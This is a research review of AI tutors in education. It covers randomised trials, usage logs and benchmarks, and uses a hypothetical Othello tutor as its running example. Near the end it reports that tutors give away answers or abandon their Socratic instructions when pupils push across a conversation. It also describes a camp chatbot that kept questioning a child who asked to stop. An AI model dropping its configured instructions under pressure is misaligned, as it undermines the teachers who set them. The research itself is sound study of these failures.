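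The researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, KQED reports, and it isn't clear that even highly motivated students would keep using the tutor on their own. The tutor introduced new content, which is a different job from discussing a mistake with the person who made it. KQED also reports that Kestin himself doubts whether today's AI can do jobs that depend on knowing the learner well, such as remembering which lessons they have had. A game record would give an Othello tutor some of that knowledge, but only about the recorded games.

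### Chatbots with and without guardrails

Hamsa Bastani, who also led the chess experiment, and her colleagues tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The school had already placed pupils in its 50 classes at random, so the researchers could assign whole classes to each condition. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised with a chatbot or with their textbook and notes, and then everyone took a test without help.

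One chatbot was like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had guardrails. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later simulation of the trial, reports that the guarded chatbot's prompt contained the solution, which made errors less likely, and that it guided pupils step by step. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils who used textbooks, and those with the guarded one solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

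On the test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than the textbook group. Pupils who had used the guarded chatbot scored no better than the textbook group, despite doing far better in practice. Othello players who kept asking for the next move showed a similar pattern, but they had chosen what to ask. The Turkish trial is much better evidence that easy answers can hurt learning, because the researchers assigned the chatbots. The guarded chatbot mainly gave hints, which can leave a pupil with little to explain.

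Guardrails also don't help pupils who ignore the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed Khan Academy's Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools, where pupils could use it during remedial mathematics practice. Assignment to Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, roughly what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. Nearly every pupil tried it, but most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *Turning Errors into Successes* adds that only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Few pupils were having the kind of conversation that a questioning tutor needs.

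A trial with British pupils revising for GCSE science, exams that most take at about 16, had a larger effect but lost many of its participants. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI platform called Medly with pupils' usual revision. Pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for the others, a gain of 0.33 SD. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the last, and the dropout rate was higher without Medly (33.2%) than with it (27.7%). The trial understates Medly's benefit if mostly weak pupils left the comparison group, and overstates it if mostly strong ones did.

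The choice of the next problem may matter as much as the conversation. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes an experiment with close to 800 high school students in Taiwan who were learning to program in Python. All of them had the same AI tutor, which would not give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while software adjusted the difficulty for the other half based on their results and their conversations with the tutor. The second group did better in the final exam. An Othello tutor could likewise use what a pupil said about b2 to choose the next position, perhaps one where the danger to the corner is harder to see.

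### The Maryland trial

The trial with the worst results for AI took place at the University of Maryland. The university had built a chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered questions using each course's slides, documents and lecture transcripts. Before opening it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked researchers to test it. The call for volunteers, *AI Pilot Research Study*, required at least two instructors of the same course to take part, so that researchers could assign the chatbot at random.

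Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, report what happened to 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. In sections of the same course, students whose instructor had the chatbot finished with grades 0.37 SD lower than the others. Their homework scores were no better or worse than the others', depending on the comparison, and never clearly higher. They also did less on the course website:

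| Measure, in sections of the same course | Difference for students with access |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Pages viewed | −0.37 SD |
| Days active | −0.51 SD |
| Participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) | −0.90 SD |

A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates that grades fell by 0.29 SD across all courses, including pairs that were only similar, but this drop is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimated drop was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

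### Did the Maryland chatbot question students?

Instructors could set the chatbot to answer directly, which was the default, or to use a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of the term. Of 3,460 student requests, 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% (about 24) asked for feedback on the student's own work. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say their findings do not establish the effects of a tutor that guides students more. The trial is therefore evidence about an optional chatbot that mainly gave direct answers.

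Bartanen, an education professor, points out in his critique *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot. About 40% of those had only one session, and most courses had almost no use. Bartanen would expect so little use to have an effect close to zero, and he thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the large negative effects for that reason alone.

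Simple arithmetic supports him. If the chatbot harmed only the 15% of students who used it, each would have had to lose about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37 SD. That would move a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class, which a few questions to a chatbot could hardly do. The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, states that the findings held even for students who had access to the chatbot but did not use it.

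If the effect is real, it must have reached students in some other way. Liu, Sweet and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university, where a chatbot on the course page may have made AI seem more acceptable and led students to rely more on private tools such as ChatGPT. Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that students in every section had access to such tools. This explanation is possible, but it needs evidence that students with the official chatbot used private ones more than other students did.

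Another possible explanation is the small number of instructors. The trial had 2,379 students but randomised only 30 instructors, 15 to each group (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). All the students in a section share an instructor, who may mark strictly or rarely use the course website. If, for example, instructors' average grades varied with an SD of 0.4 for reasons unrelated to AI, two groups of 15 instructors would differ by 0.29 SD or more about one time in 20 by chance. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects but not between instructors, and it leaves fewer instructors to compare.

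Participation depends even more on the instructor. Moving a weekly discussion from the website to the classroom, for example, lowers a whole section's recorded participation without changing how much anyone studies.

Even so, the Maryland result may not be a fluke. Random assignment makes a lopsided split of instructors unlikely, and grades and participation both fell. But the trial is weak evidence that AI tutors harm students, and it provides almost no evidence about tutors that ask questions. The provost told Palmer that the university had no clear findings and would continue to withhold the chatbot from general use.

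### Nineteen universities with the opposite result

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design the AI. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each class was randomly assigned to get its instructor's design immediately or a term later. The researchers measured learning only with supervised exams taken without AI.

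Exam scores rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared class averages and by 0.32 SD when they compared individual students. The lower figure is safer because class averages include everyone, while the individual scores leave out students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their data. Its uncertainty range is still wide, from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. The researchers also removed classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use, which is a sensible rule for measuring what students can do alone, but they had not planned to do this.

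This design controls for differences between teachers better than Maryland's did. Li, Bray and colleagues compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, then compared those changes between classes with and without AI. An instructor who marks strictly does so in both periods, so the effect of the strictness largely cancels out.

Nineteen classes had coaching chatbots that used some form of Socratic questioning, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. This is much closer to a questioning tutor than the Maryland default. Eight classes had interactive simulations and eight had role-play with AI characters, which come closer still to questioning students about their own decisions. But the average class combined three kinds of use, and the trial was too small to separate their effects,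 so it is unclear whether the questions, the extra practice or the simulations raised the scores.

Instructors also found it hard to make the chatbot ask questions instead of giving answers. One changed the prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Another instructor noticed that some students used the AI a lot while the rest tried it once.

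### Why the results clash

The trials differ in several ways at once.

| Trial | Time with the AI | How students came to use it | Result without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, fence problems | One short session | Built into every problem | 0.24 SD better than explanations |
| Harvard physics | Scheduled sessions | Supervised over Zoom | Better than an active class |
| GRE preparation | One hour | Assigned by the researchers | Equivalent to human tutors overall |
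| Turkish high school, guarded chatbot | Four sessions | Assigned practice in class | No better than textbooks |
| American schools, Khanmigo | Two years | Optional during practice | 0.06 to 0.08 SD better a year |
| 19 universities | One term | Varied by class | 0.26 SD better |
| Maryland | One term | Optional, 15% ever used it | 0.37 SD worse |

The trials' results differ partly because the trials differ in length. A one-hour trial usually ends with a test on what the learner has just practised, while a year-long trial may end with a standardised test that covers much more. Equally good teaching could produce a gain of 0.24 SD on fence problems and one of 0.07 SD on a year's mathematics. But length can't be the whole explanation, because students at the 19 universities gained over a full term, and Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot did worse after only four sessions.

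Supervision probably helps too, because someone has to notice when a chatbot asks too many questions or a student stops trying. Tutors vetted LearnLM's messages, and the Harvard researchers watched their students work. Using a chatbot in class is not enough, though, since the Turkish pupils used the ordinary chatbot as part of their lessons and still learned less.

Required use is a better-supported explanation. The tutor in the fence experiment always started the conversation, while pupils in the Khanmigo trial seldom turned to theirs after a mistake. Among students who did use AI, Contractor and Reyes found that those who used it as a tutor still had their gains a week later, while the gains faded for those who had it write for them. The students chose how to use it, so stronger students may have been more likely to use it as a tutor. Requiring use also has a drawback, as LearnLM's supervisors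 found when pupils lost patience.

Low use can explain a result near zero but not a large loss like Maryland's, which leaves displaced study or luck. Students who expected AI to help them later might have posted less and skipped more quizzes, and their grades could have suffered. Results from the 19 universities loosely fit this account, since course activity there did not change measurably and scores rose. But displaced study is an odd explanation for students who never opened the chatbot, and with 30 instructors, luck is at least as plausible.

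AI can also displace thinking when study time stays the same. Turkish pupils who practised with the ordinary chatbot had as much time as those who used textbooks, and they solved more problems but learned less. But displacement isn't always harmful. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they scored higher.

A tutor for a game is most likely to displace play itself. In the ten minutes a pupil spends answering questions after an Othello game, they could have played most of a second one, and a pupil who dreads the questions may play fewer games. A school that tries such a tutor should therefore count how many games its pupils still choose to play.

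## What records of real use show

In most of the trials, researchers made sure that learners used the tutor. Outside a trial, a pupil who has just lost at Othello can ignore the tutor's question, type one word or ask for the answer. Logs and transcripts from classes, camps and apps show how often learners do these things. These records are weaker evidence about learning than the trials, because few of the studies that collected them tested learners afterwards and most had no comparison group.

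### Nine children and their robots

Children at a summer camp in an American city spent two weeks designing and programming robots for a closing show. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of them, aged 9 to 13, talked to a chatbot about what they were making. The children had chosen what their robots should do, say and wear, so talking about them was close to answering questions about their own play. But the chatbot worked only from the conversation and couldn't see the robots or their programs.

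The researchers wrote its main questions in advance to cover the child's goals, plans, progress, changes of mind and feelings about the show, and ordinary code decided the order. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 judged whether each typed answer had enough detail. If it did, the code moved on. If not, the model wrote a follow-up question and judged the next answer in the same way. After three follow-ups the code moved on regardless, a limit much like the one in the Othello policy sketched earlier.

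The chatbot's follow-up questions drew fuller answers in some conversations. One child answered "coding" when the chatbot asked what they had got done that day. When it asked what exactly, the child wrote, "I coded my robot to move and say word problems." Another child said they felt "the same" about being a technology creator, then "idk". When the chatbot asked what made them feel unsure, they wrote, "Because I don't know how to code."

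The children's typed answers averaged about four words, and the chatbot's messages about 14. The model wrote 24 follow-ups, and only nine drew a fuller answer. The average reply grew from 2.6 words to 3.6, though some children wrote less when the chatbot pressed them.

In four of the 15 unsuccessful follow-ups, the chatbot misread what the child was talking about. One child said they had worked on "your hair and your lashes", which were part of the robot's design, and the chatbot replied that this didn't seem to be about the day's work. When another child kept mentioning hair, the chatbot asked narrower and narrower questions until the child typed "idk". Giving the chatbot a list of the camp's activities would probably have prevented both mistakes.

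In the other 11 cases, the model kept questioning a child who wanted to stop. Most of these came from one child, who told the chatbot to leave them alone and was then asked for "just one small thing" about their day. The model was meant to look for detail, so it treated the refusal, which had none, as a poor answer. A separate check for refusals before the check for detail would have ended the conversation there.

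The model also made the opposite mistake of accepting thin answers. By the researchers' count, it caught 23 and missed 12, including "because" as a reply to "Why do you feel that way?" One child gave vague, loosely related answers throughout and never got a follow-up.

The rule itself was also flawed, because the model followed up only on weak answers. A child who wanted to turn the robot into a "nonchalant monster" by covering it in fur got encouragement but no question about the idea. An Othello tutor that worked the same way would keep questioning a pupil who types "dunno" but ask nothing more of one who proposes an interesting rule about corners.

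The children's opinions of the chatbot varied as much as their answers. One enjoyed it "finding out all the stuff that I have accomplished so far". Another complained about the number of questions ("like 10 questions, he asked me like 27"), and a third would have preferred to ask the questions.

The study didn't test what the children learned or include a group that built robots without the chatbot, so it can't show that the questions improved anyone's robot or understanding. The children also chatted away from their workstations, and none of them used the option to speak instead of typing. A tutor inside a game might get longer answers, but length is a poor measure of thinking, as Alavi and colleagues' quiz suggested. An Othello pupil could show exactly what they had understood by clicking on the square White needed.

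### A tutor that could see the work

The confusion over hair and lashes suggests that a tutor would do better with a record of the learner's work. CoSMoAgent, the GPT-5 agent in *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning*, read the logs of 11 pairs of American high school pupils as they programmed a simulated truck and then delivery drones in a six-week course. The agent was supposed to respond with a question when pupils asked for a solution or showed a misconception. It made more concrete suggestions as their programs improved. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* covers the same 11 pairs, so the two papers provide only one set of evidence.

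The pairs decided when to talk to the agent, and they did so sparingly. Over three tasks, they made about 7,000 logged actions and had 238 exchanges with it, or about one exchange for every 30 actions.

Pupils often ignored the agent's questions. One pair asked how to know where to drop a package, and the agent asked what decides how far a package travels before it lands. "That's not what I asked it at all!" one of the pupils said. The pair generally ignored the agent's questions and used it mainly to confirm that their program was right.

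But a question could be useful even when the pupil didn't reply to the agent. A pupil in another pair asked how to calculate a vertical displacement, and the agent asked which quantities affect it. The pupil turned to his partner and suggested that gravity is how far something moves vertically over time. This was wrong, but it started a discussion, and the pair then made 288 changes and tests without asking the agent for anything. The chat log shows only that the pupil didn't answer. The researchers knew what had happened because they had also recorded the pupils' voices and screens.

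The researchers looked closely at two pairs, one that sent the agent 7 messages over the three tasks and one that sent 48. On a test before and after the course, the first pair gained on average 52% of the marks they had originally missed, and the second 45%. The pair that sent more messages gained slightly less, but it had also started lower, with 16.0 marks out of 32 against 19.5, and pupils who know less have more reason to ask. The researchers chose these two pairs because their gains were similar, so the similarity is not evidence about the rest of the class.

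However, the talkative pair often followed the agent's suggestions without testing their program between changes, and over the three tasks they did less of the careful trial and error that the researchers considered productive. The Othello players did something similar when they kept asking for the next move.

Across all 11 pairs, pupils gave better answers to the agent's questions as their programs improved, and they asked for help less. Both trends are consistent with scaffolding that fades. However, the agent judged which answers showed understanding, and pupils know more near the end of a task than at the start, with or without an agent. The school setting ruled out random assignment, and the researchers don't claim that the agent caused either trend.

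On a five-point scale, pupils gave 3.88 to the statement that CoSMoAgent's questions made them think about their model, but only 2.69 to the statement that it understood what they were doing. The second score is surprisingly low, since the agent read every change they made. Someone who asks a question and gets another question back may conclude that the other side hasn't understood. A teacher on the project thought pupils had become used to ChatGPT, which was "so desperate to provide help". Pupils might have responded better to CoSMoAgent if it had shown them that it could see their program ("your truck brakes after the stop sign") before asking anything.

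### When the game needs an answer

A game can also make the learner's explanation part of winning. In *SciStory: Pollinators*, pupils must persuade a town's mayor to use an empty plot for either a community garden or a parking lot. They question the townspeople, take notes and draft an argument, and a character powered by a language model comments on the draft. The model also receives data from the game, such as which characters the pupils have met and how many notes they have taken. The designers wanted it to direct pupils to a character with useful information instead of giving them the evidence.

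In *SciStory*, Humburg, Danish and colleagues (2025) tested the game with three fifth-grade classes in rural Indiana. Pupils used the comments to revise their arguments several times, far more than most children did with the robot chatbot. But the game's rules made revision hard to avoid, because pupils who failed to persuade the mayor could not finish until they had met every character, taken six notes and tried three times.

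Pupils became frustrated when they added detail to their argument and then got much the same criticism a second or third time. The children at the robot camp made the same complaint, and both chatbots ran on the same small model. The SciStory designers think a larger model might recognise improvements better. They also noticed their chatbot asking for evidence that the game didn't contain, such as statistics about gardens.

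Pupils could press a button on the screen at any time to get help from a bee called Tulip, but they rarely did. Several groups complained that they didn't know where to go next. Tulip could have told them, but it was easier to call an adult. The Khanmigo trial found the same reluctance in a much larger sample. Tulip's designers are now considering points in the story where players must talk to the bee before they can go on.

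Srivastava, Humburg and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of LLM-Powered Conversational Agents in Supporting Inquiry*, analyzed the logs of 15 groups. The LLM-powered characters helped groups find information, revise their ideas and reflect on them, but sometimes steered them in ways that limited their exploration. Advice to see the beekeeper, for instance, would also decide where the group went next. No group played without the characters, so it is unknown how much exploration the groups lost, and some might have given up early without the help.

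The same could happen in Othello. If a tutor always asks about corners, pupils will learn to think about corners, and some will stop noticing anything else.

### Learners who liked the explanation

Another game, *Ethan's Life in Beijing*, teaches Chinese through a story with reading questions. After a wrong answer, the player can press a button to start a conversation about it with an AI tutor. The software gives the tutor good grounding by sending it the question, the options, the right answer and the player's choice. The tutor then explains the mistake in Chinese and English instead of questioning the player, so the game shows how learners use help with their own mistakes but provides little evidence about tutors that ask questions.

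*Helpful or Harmful?* (2025) reports on 31 international students at a university in China who played a game for about an hour. They opened 82 chats, and most ended after a single question and reply. Over half the chats were about something other than the Chinese in the game, such as how to work the controls. The learners said they were satisfied with 57% of the chats and dissatisfied with 5%.

Learners who liked their chats more did not improve more. In the 41 chats for which the researchers had answers from just before and just after, learners answered 71% of the questions correctly before the chat and 88% after it. One question before and one after each chat is a crude measure, and with so few chats the study could have missed a modest link between satisfaction and learning. Still, the result agrees with the Othello study, where feeling successful was also a poor guide to later play.

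The tutor may have contributed little to the rise from 71% to 88%. People tend to ask for help after they get something wrong, so the question before a chat is more likely than usual to be one they missed. Their next answer would probably be better on average even without the tutor. To measure the tutor's effect, the researchers would need to compare these players with others who made the same mistakes but could not ask it for help.

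The same problem makes the study's strangest result hard to interpret. Players did better after chats about the controls, or after small talk, than after chats about vocabulary and grammar. The researchers suspect that explanations of the Chinese encouraged players to rely on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves. That may be true, but players who ask about grammar are probably struggling with it, while those who ask about the controls may be reading the Chinese well.

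One of the chats unrelated to the game ran to seven exchanges. A learner introduced a classmate, the tutor asked what interesting things had happened in class recently, and the learner then described their home town. This was still useful Chinese practice. The researchers recommend that the tutor follow each explanation with a similar example for the player to try, which would make it more like a questioning tutor.

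### Simulated students answer, real ones wander off

Developers often test tutors on benchmarks, standard collections of tasks or conversations for comparing AI models. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, asked whether the students in these benchmarks behave like real ones. They gathered more than 9,000 conversations from nine collections and had a language model score the tutor and the student. The tutor's score measured how far it guided the student instead of telling them the answer. The student's score, called uptake, measured whether they followed the guidance, for example by answering the tutor's question or trying a suggested step. Uptake runs from −1, where the student sets the direction, to +1, where the student follows the tutor.

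| Conversations | Students | Average uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | Mostly simulated, school level | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Khan Academy's tutor | Real, school level | 0.68 |
| English-writing tutor | Real, university | 0.36 |
| Study chatbot for science and engineering | Real, university | 0.30 |
| Two chatbots without instructions to guide | Real, university | −0.07 and −0.02 |

The Khan Academy collection holds selected examples of effective use, which probably explains its high score. The other two guiding chatbots better reflect ordinary use, and judging by the scores, their students followed the guidance about half as often as the benchmark students did. In one conversation, the study chatbot kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. A tutor that does well on such a benchmark can guide a willing student, but these benchmarks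 hardly test whether it can guide one who replies "just tell me".

The gap has several possible causes. Uptake was 0.76 in one benchmark that used real pupils with human tutors. Neagu and colleagues point out that a student can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude or slow, which is harder with a human tutor. But the pupils were also younger than the university students and were doing school mathematics. Their tutors opened the conversation, whereas in the real deployments the student did, usually with a request. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

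Among the three guiding chatbots, conversations with more guidance also had somewhat more uptake, with a correlation of 0.35. Guidance may increase uptake, but willing students may also receive more guidance, as the Othello players who thought aloud did.

Students may also have good reasons not to take up a tutor's question. Neagu and colleagues argue that a student who has been stuck for hours may reasonably want an answer, and that a student who changes the subject may know what help they need. The uptake score doesn't distinguish these students from lazy ones. If the tutor asks the Othello pupil what White could do after b2, and the pupil replies, "What if I'd waited a move?", the pupil has ignored the question but had a better idea. The study had no later test to show which changes of subject helped students learn.

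### Chats that teachers set up

Learners are more likely to reply when a teacher has made the conversation part of the lesson. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that lets teachers write hidden instructions for an AI and an opening message for the class. Pupils talk to the AI individually while the teacher watches on a dashboard and joins in where needed. In spring 2025, 16 teachers in Washington State used the tool with 878 pupils, who had 1,479 conversations, mostly in English and science.

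On average, 85% of a class took part, and half the conversations had at least 14 messages, counting both the AI's and the pupils'. The AI and the pupils stayed fully on task in 71% of the conversations and went badly off task in fewer than 1%. This fits the low use of optional tutors in the trials.

A pupil can exchange 14 messages with an AI and stay on topic without giving a reason for anything. The researchers used a four-level scale of thinking: recalling facts, applying concepts, reasoning with evidence, and extended work over time. Teachers nearly always aimed for the second or third level. In 38% of the conversations, the pupil never reached the level the teacher was aiming for, and the share was close to half when the teacher wanted reasoning with evidence.

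Two kinds of instruction were associated with better conversations. Some teachers set a stopping point, such as when the pupil had produced two points backed by evidence, and the shortfall in their lessons was 0.22 of a level smaller. When teachers told the AI not to give direct answers, it gave final answers 8.5 percentage points less often. Teachers wrote their own instructions, so those who set a stopping point may also have planned better lessons. Either instruction takes little effort to add in any case.

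When teachers could set up the AI as they liked, few built a strict questioning tutor. About 37% of their instructions asked for Socratic questions, 5% required pupils to attempt a problem before getting help, and 42% included nothing about how to guide pupils.

These figures probably show the tool at its best. The teachers were paid volunteers, and five of the 21 recruits never used it with a class. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it. A language model classified the level of thinking in the transcripts, and a human checker agreed with 87% of its most important labels in a sample of 50. This method will underrate pupils who think hard but type only short replies such as "ok". The study had no test or comparison class, so it can't show whether pupils learned more than they would have in an ordinary class discussion.

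### Who asks for help

Some records compare learners' use of a tutor with their later results. Among about 6,000 pupils with access to Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, regular users did 0.11 SD better. That is slightly more than Khanmigo achieved in a randomised trial, but it isn't an estimate of what Goblins caused. Pupils who use an optional tutor every week probably also do their homework, and diligence could explain all of such a small gap. The figure could also understate the tutor's benefit, if the most regular users were pupils whose teachers had sent them to it because they were behind.

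Self-selection can make a tutor look worse than it is, although researchers often assume the opposite. Of the two CoSMoAgent pairs, the one that knew less asked for more help. The direction of the bias depends on which students the tool attracts, and message logs don't record that. The Maryland trial had other weaknesses, but it avoided this problem by counting all students with access, whether or not they used the chatbot.

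Chess has the largest records of people seeking feedback on their own play. On the website Lichess, a player can have an engine go over a finished game and mark the mistakes, but the engine doesn't ask the player any questions. According to *Who Benefits from AI?*, the study of these records mentioned earlier, players asked for an analysis more often after games that had gone well, although analysing failures was associated with better play later. Stronger players asked more often, were more likely to look at their failures, and gained more from the feedback, which widened the gap between strong and weak players.

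Those gains are hard to interpret because players who study a painful loss may be the sort who improve anyway. The evidence on who asks is firmer because the logs record it directly, and it fits with some pupils never calling Tulip and others leaving Khanmigo closed. An Othello tutor that waits for players to ask will probably be used mostly by the better ones, to discuss games they won. This is another reason for the tutor to start the conversation itself after the game.

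## Errors the tutor makes across a conversation

In some of those recorded conversations, the chatbot, rather than the learner, made the mistake. The robot-camp chatbot, for example, mistook a remark about hair and lashes for a change of subject. A few such cases show that an error can happen but not how often, so researchers also test tutors directly.

In expert annotation, people who know the subject read a tutor's messages and mark the wrong ones. In benchmarks, another language model usually judges the replies, and some add a simulated student so the conversation can run for several turns. AI judges make large tests practical, but they can be poor at judging teaching, so the error rates they produce partly reflect the judge's own mistakes. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes an earlier test in which one AI judge's ratings of tutoring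 replies agreed poorly with human ratings and often ran in the opposite direction.

### A game coach with real players

Real players ask TactiNavi, the game coach that attaches conditions to its advice, about their own characters and battles. It tells them what to do instead of asking them questions, but few other tests come as close to a learner's own play.

Liu and colleagues sampled 1,122 of TactiNavi's replies from 246 sessions over six days. Experts on the game labelled 294 of them for correctness and traced errors to the stage where they arose. A language model scored the rest against the game's data, with automatic checks on points such as whether the player owned the recommended character. About 83% to 84% of the replies were correct in each two-day period.

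The experts traced 30 of TactiNavi's failures to a particular stage, and 28 of them arose while the software was preparing or writing the reply. The errors rarely came from its knowledge base. The coach misstated the facts it had, went beyond them or left out a relevant one. An Othello tutor with a perfect record of the game could make the same kinds of error, such as asking why a pupil "gave up the edge" when they had given up the corner.

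Experts and the AI judge both labelled 154 replies. The experts found 19 wrong and the judge found 18, but only ten replies were on both lists. The judge was the same model that wrote the coach's replies, so it may miss some of the coach's errors.

TactiNavi answered 82.0% of strategy questions correctly when it had written strategies with explicit conditions, against 57.9% when it had only separate facts about characters and game mechanics. A plain prose guide to the same strategies did just as well (82.5%), but the conditions helped when the researchers changed the player's situation so that a strategy's requirement was unmet or impossible to check. TactiNavi then misapplied the strategy 10.4% of the time with the conditions and 18.1% with the prose guide. That difference rests on only 36 questions and narrowly misses statistical significance.

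Most of the developers' other repairs did not help. When the researchers reran the unchanged coach on questions it had got wrong, 38.4% of the new replies were right, because a language model can word its answer differently each time. Of 15 sets of changes that the developers had released, 13 did no better than such a rerun. Another set raised correctness by 25 points on the questions it was meant for but lowered it by 20.8 points on others. One good reply to a previously failed question is therefore weak evidence that a change to a tutor's prompt worked.

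### Describing a position that never occurred

*Why a chess coach shouldn’t be allowed to invent the position*, a post on the chess site Lichess, gives a typical example. An AI review tells a player that they missed a chance to attack a pinned knight and open a file, but no knight was pinned. The post describes its writer's own review tool, in which an engine analyses the game first and the explanation has to follow that analysis. The post reports no error counts.

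Hebbar and colleagues measured this kind of error in the chess commentaries described earlier. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate (10.0%), and GPT-5.4 was in the middle of the range (22.0%). DeepSeek V4 Pro got 36.7% of its claims wrong, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more than half wrong. With tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro's error rate fell to 14.6%.

The kind of error also depended on the model. The small open models often put pieces on the wrong squares. The strongest models mostly read the current board correctly but made mistakes when describing what would happen several moves later. Tools removed most of the simple mistakes but left errors about whether a tactic would work. An Othello tutor can therefore fairly safely say "White went to a1", but ordinary code should check a claim like "If you had played f6, White would have had to go to g7". In *Representation-Aligned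 Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), training on chess commentary made models better at reading the board, but they still struggled to track it through longer sequences of moves.

Fluent writing hides these errors from judges as well as pupils. Hebbar and colleagues gave the same commentaries to an older AI judge that didn't check claims against the board. It rated 97% of the commentaries that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools highly for relevance, and the rate was the same for those in which at least half the claims were false.

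Invented facts seem to be a smaller problem in school mathematics, where LearnLM's supervisors found only five factual errors in its drafts.

### Misreading why the learner made a move

If a pupil plays b2 as a deliberate gamble and the tutor mistakes it for a grab at four discs, the tutor will ask about counting discs, and the pupil will be answering a question about a mistake they didn't make. None of these tests directly measures how often tutors misread the reason for a move.

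*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers worked with teaching specialists to write 12 rules for tutoring school mathematics well, such as not solving the problem for the student. A language model played the student and at each turn acted out one of nine situations, such as drifting off topic or asking for the answer. All nine were equally likely, so situations that are rare in real tutoring came up as often as common ones. An AI judge then decided whether the tutor's reply followed the rules that applied.

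All eight models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worst at clarifying ambiguous messages and at Socratic questioning, the two skills a questioning tutor needs most. The judge agreed with the correct labels 84% of the time overall, but only 77% on whether the tutor had revealed too much. It also tended to be too strict, so the models' scores may be somewhat too low.

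Chess gives a further hint that models can't easily guess a player's thinking. In *StudentSim*, GPT-5.4 tried to imitate particular Lichess players and chose the move the player had made only 23% of the time, compared with 51% for a model trained on the player's own games. Predicting a move is different from explaining it, but a tutor that can't predict a player's moves should be cautious about explaining them.

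The tutor can get missing information by asking the pupil, which is the reason to open with "What did you expect White to do?" It also has to avoid assuming facts it doesn't have. When TactiNavi lacked the information to decide whether a strategy suited a player, it decided anyway 26.4% of the time with the prose guide and 15.3% of the time with explicit conditions.

### Giving the answer away

A tutor can give away an answer without stating it. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tutoring, counts it as a leak if a tutor replies "20 + 4" to a pupil working out 2 × 12, but not if the tutor confirms what the pupil has already worked out. In Othello, "try the sixth square down in column f" would be a leak, just as naming f6 would.

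Pupils who want the answer usually ask more than once. Models tend to reveal it, partly because of how developers train them. According to *The Assistance Dilemma*, standard training rewards one helpful reply at a time and penalises a model for withholding information, while the benefit of withholding an answer comes later.

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared single replies with longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It used 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in which a pupil starts with an ordinary problem and pushes a little harder in each of five to eight messages. Three AI models voted on whether each of the 11 tutors had done something harmful to learning. The tutors were ten older open models and GPT-5-mini.

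In single replies, the most careful models gave away the answer about 14% to 16% of the time, and one large open model did so in 37.9% of its chemistry replies. The researchers did not report the same figure for whole conversations. They did report how often a tutor enabled shortcuts, such as letting the pupil skip the thinking or doing an assignment for them. For GPT-5-mini this was far more common in the conversations:

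| Subject | Single question | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 16% | 76% |
| Chemistry | 26% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 50% | 90% |

The study's best-known result, a rise from 17.7% to 77.8%, covers only one of the 11 kinds of harm, in which pupils trust the AI too much, lose their independence or become attached to it. Averaged over all 11 kinds, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, while false or misleading information became much rarer in the conversations. Hazra and colleagues kept only questions and conversations that an AI filter rated as likely to lead to bad tutoring, so the rates describe tutoring under pressure rather than in an average lesson.

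Pupils can also persuade some tutors to abandon their instructions. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* that further training makes this less common.

Keeping the answer out of the tutor's prompt is simpler. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) had models teach with multiple-choice questions but never showed the teaching model the answer options, so it could not point to the right one. An Othello program could likewise tell the model why b2 failed but withhold f6 until the code triggers an explanation. The model would then have fewer facts for judging the pupil's own suggestions, so code would have to check them.

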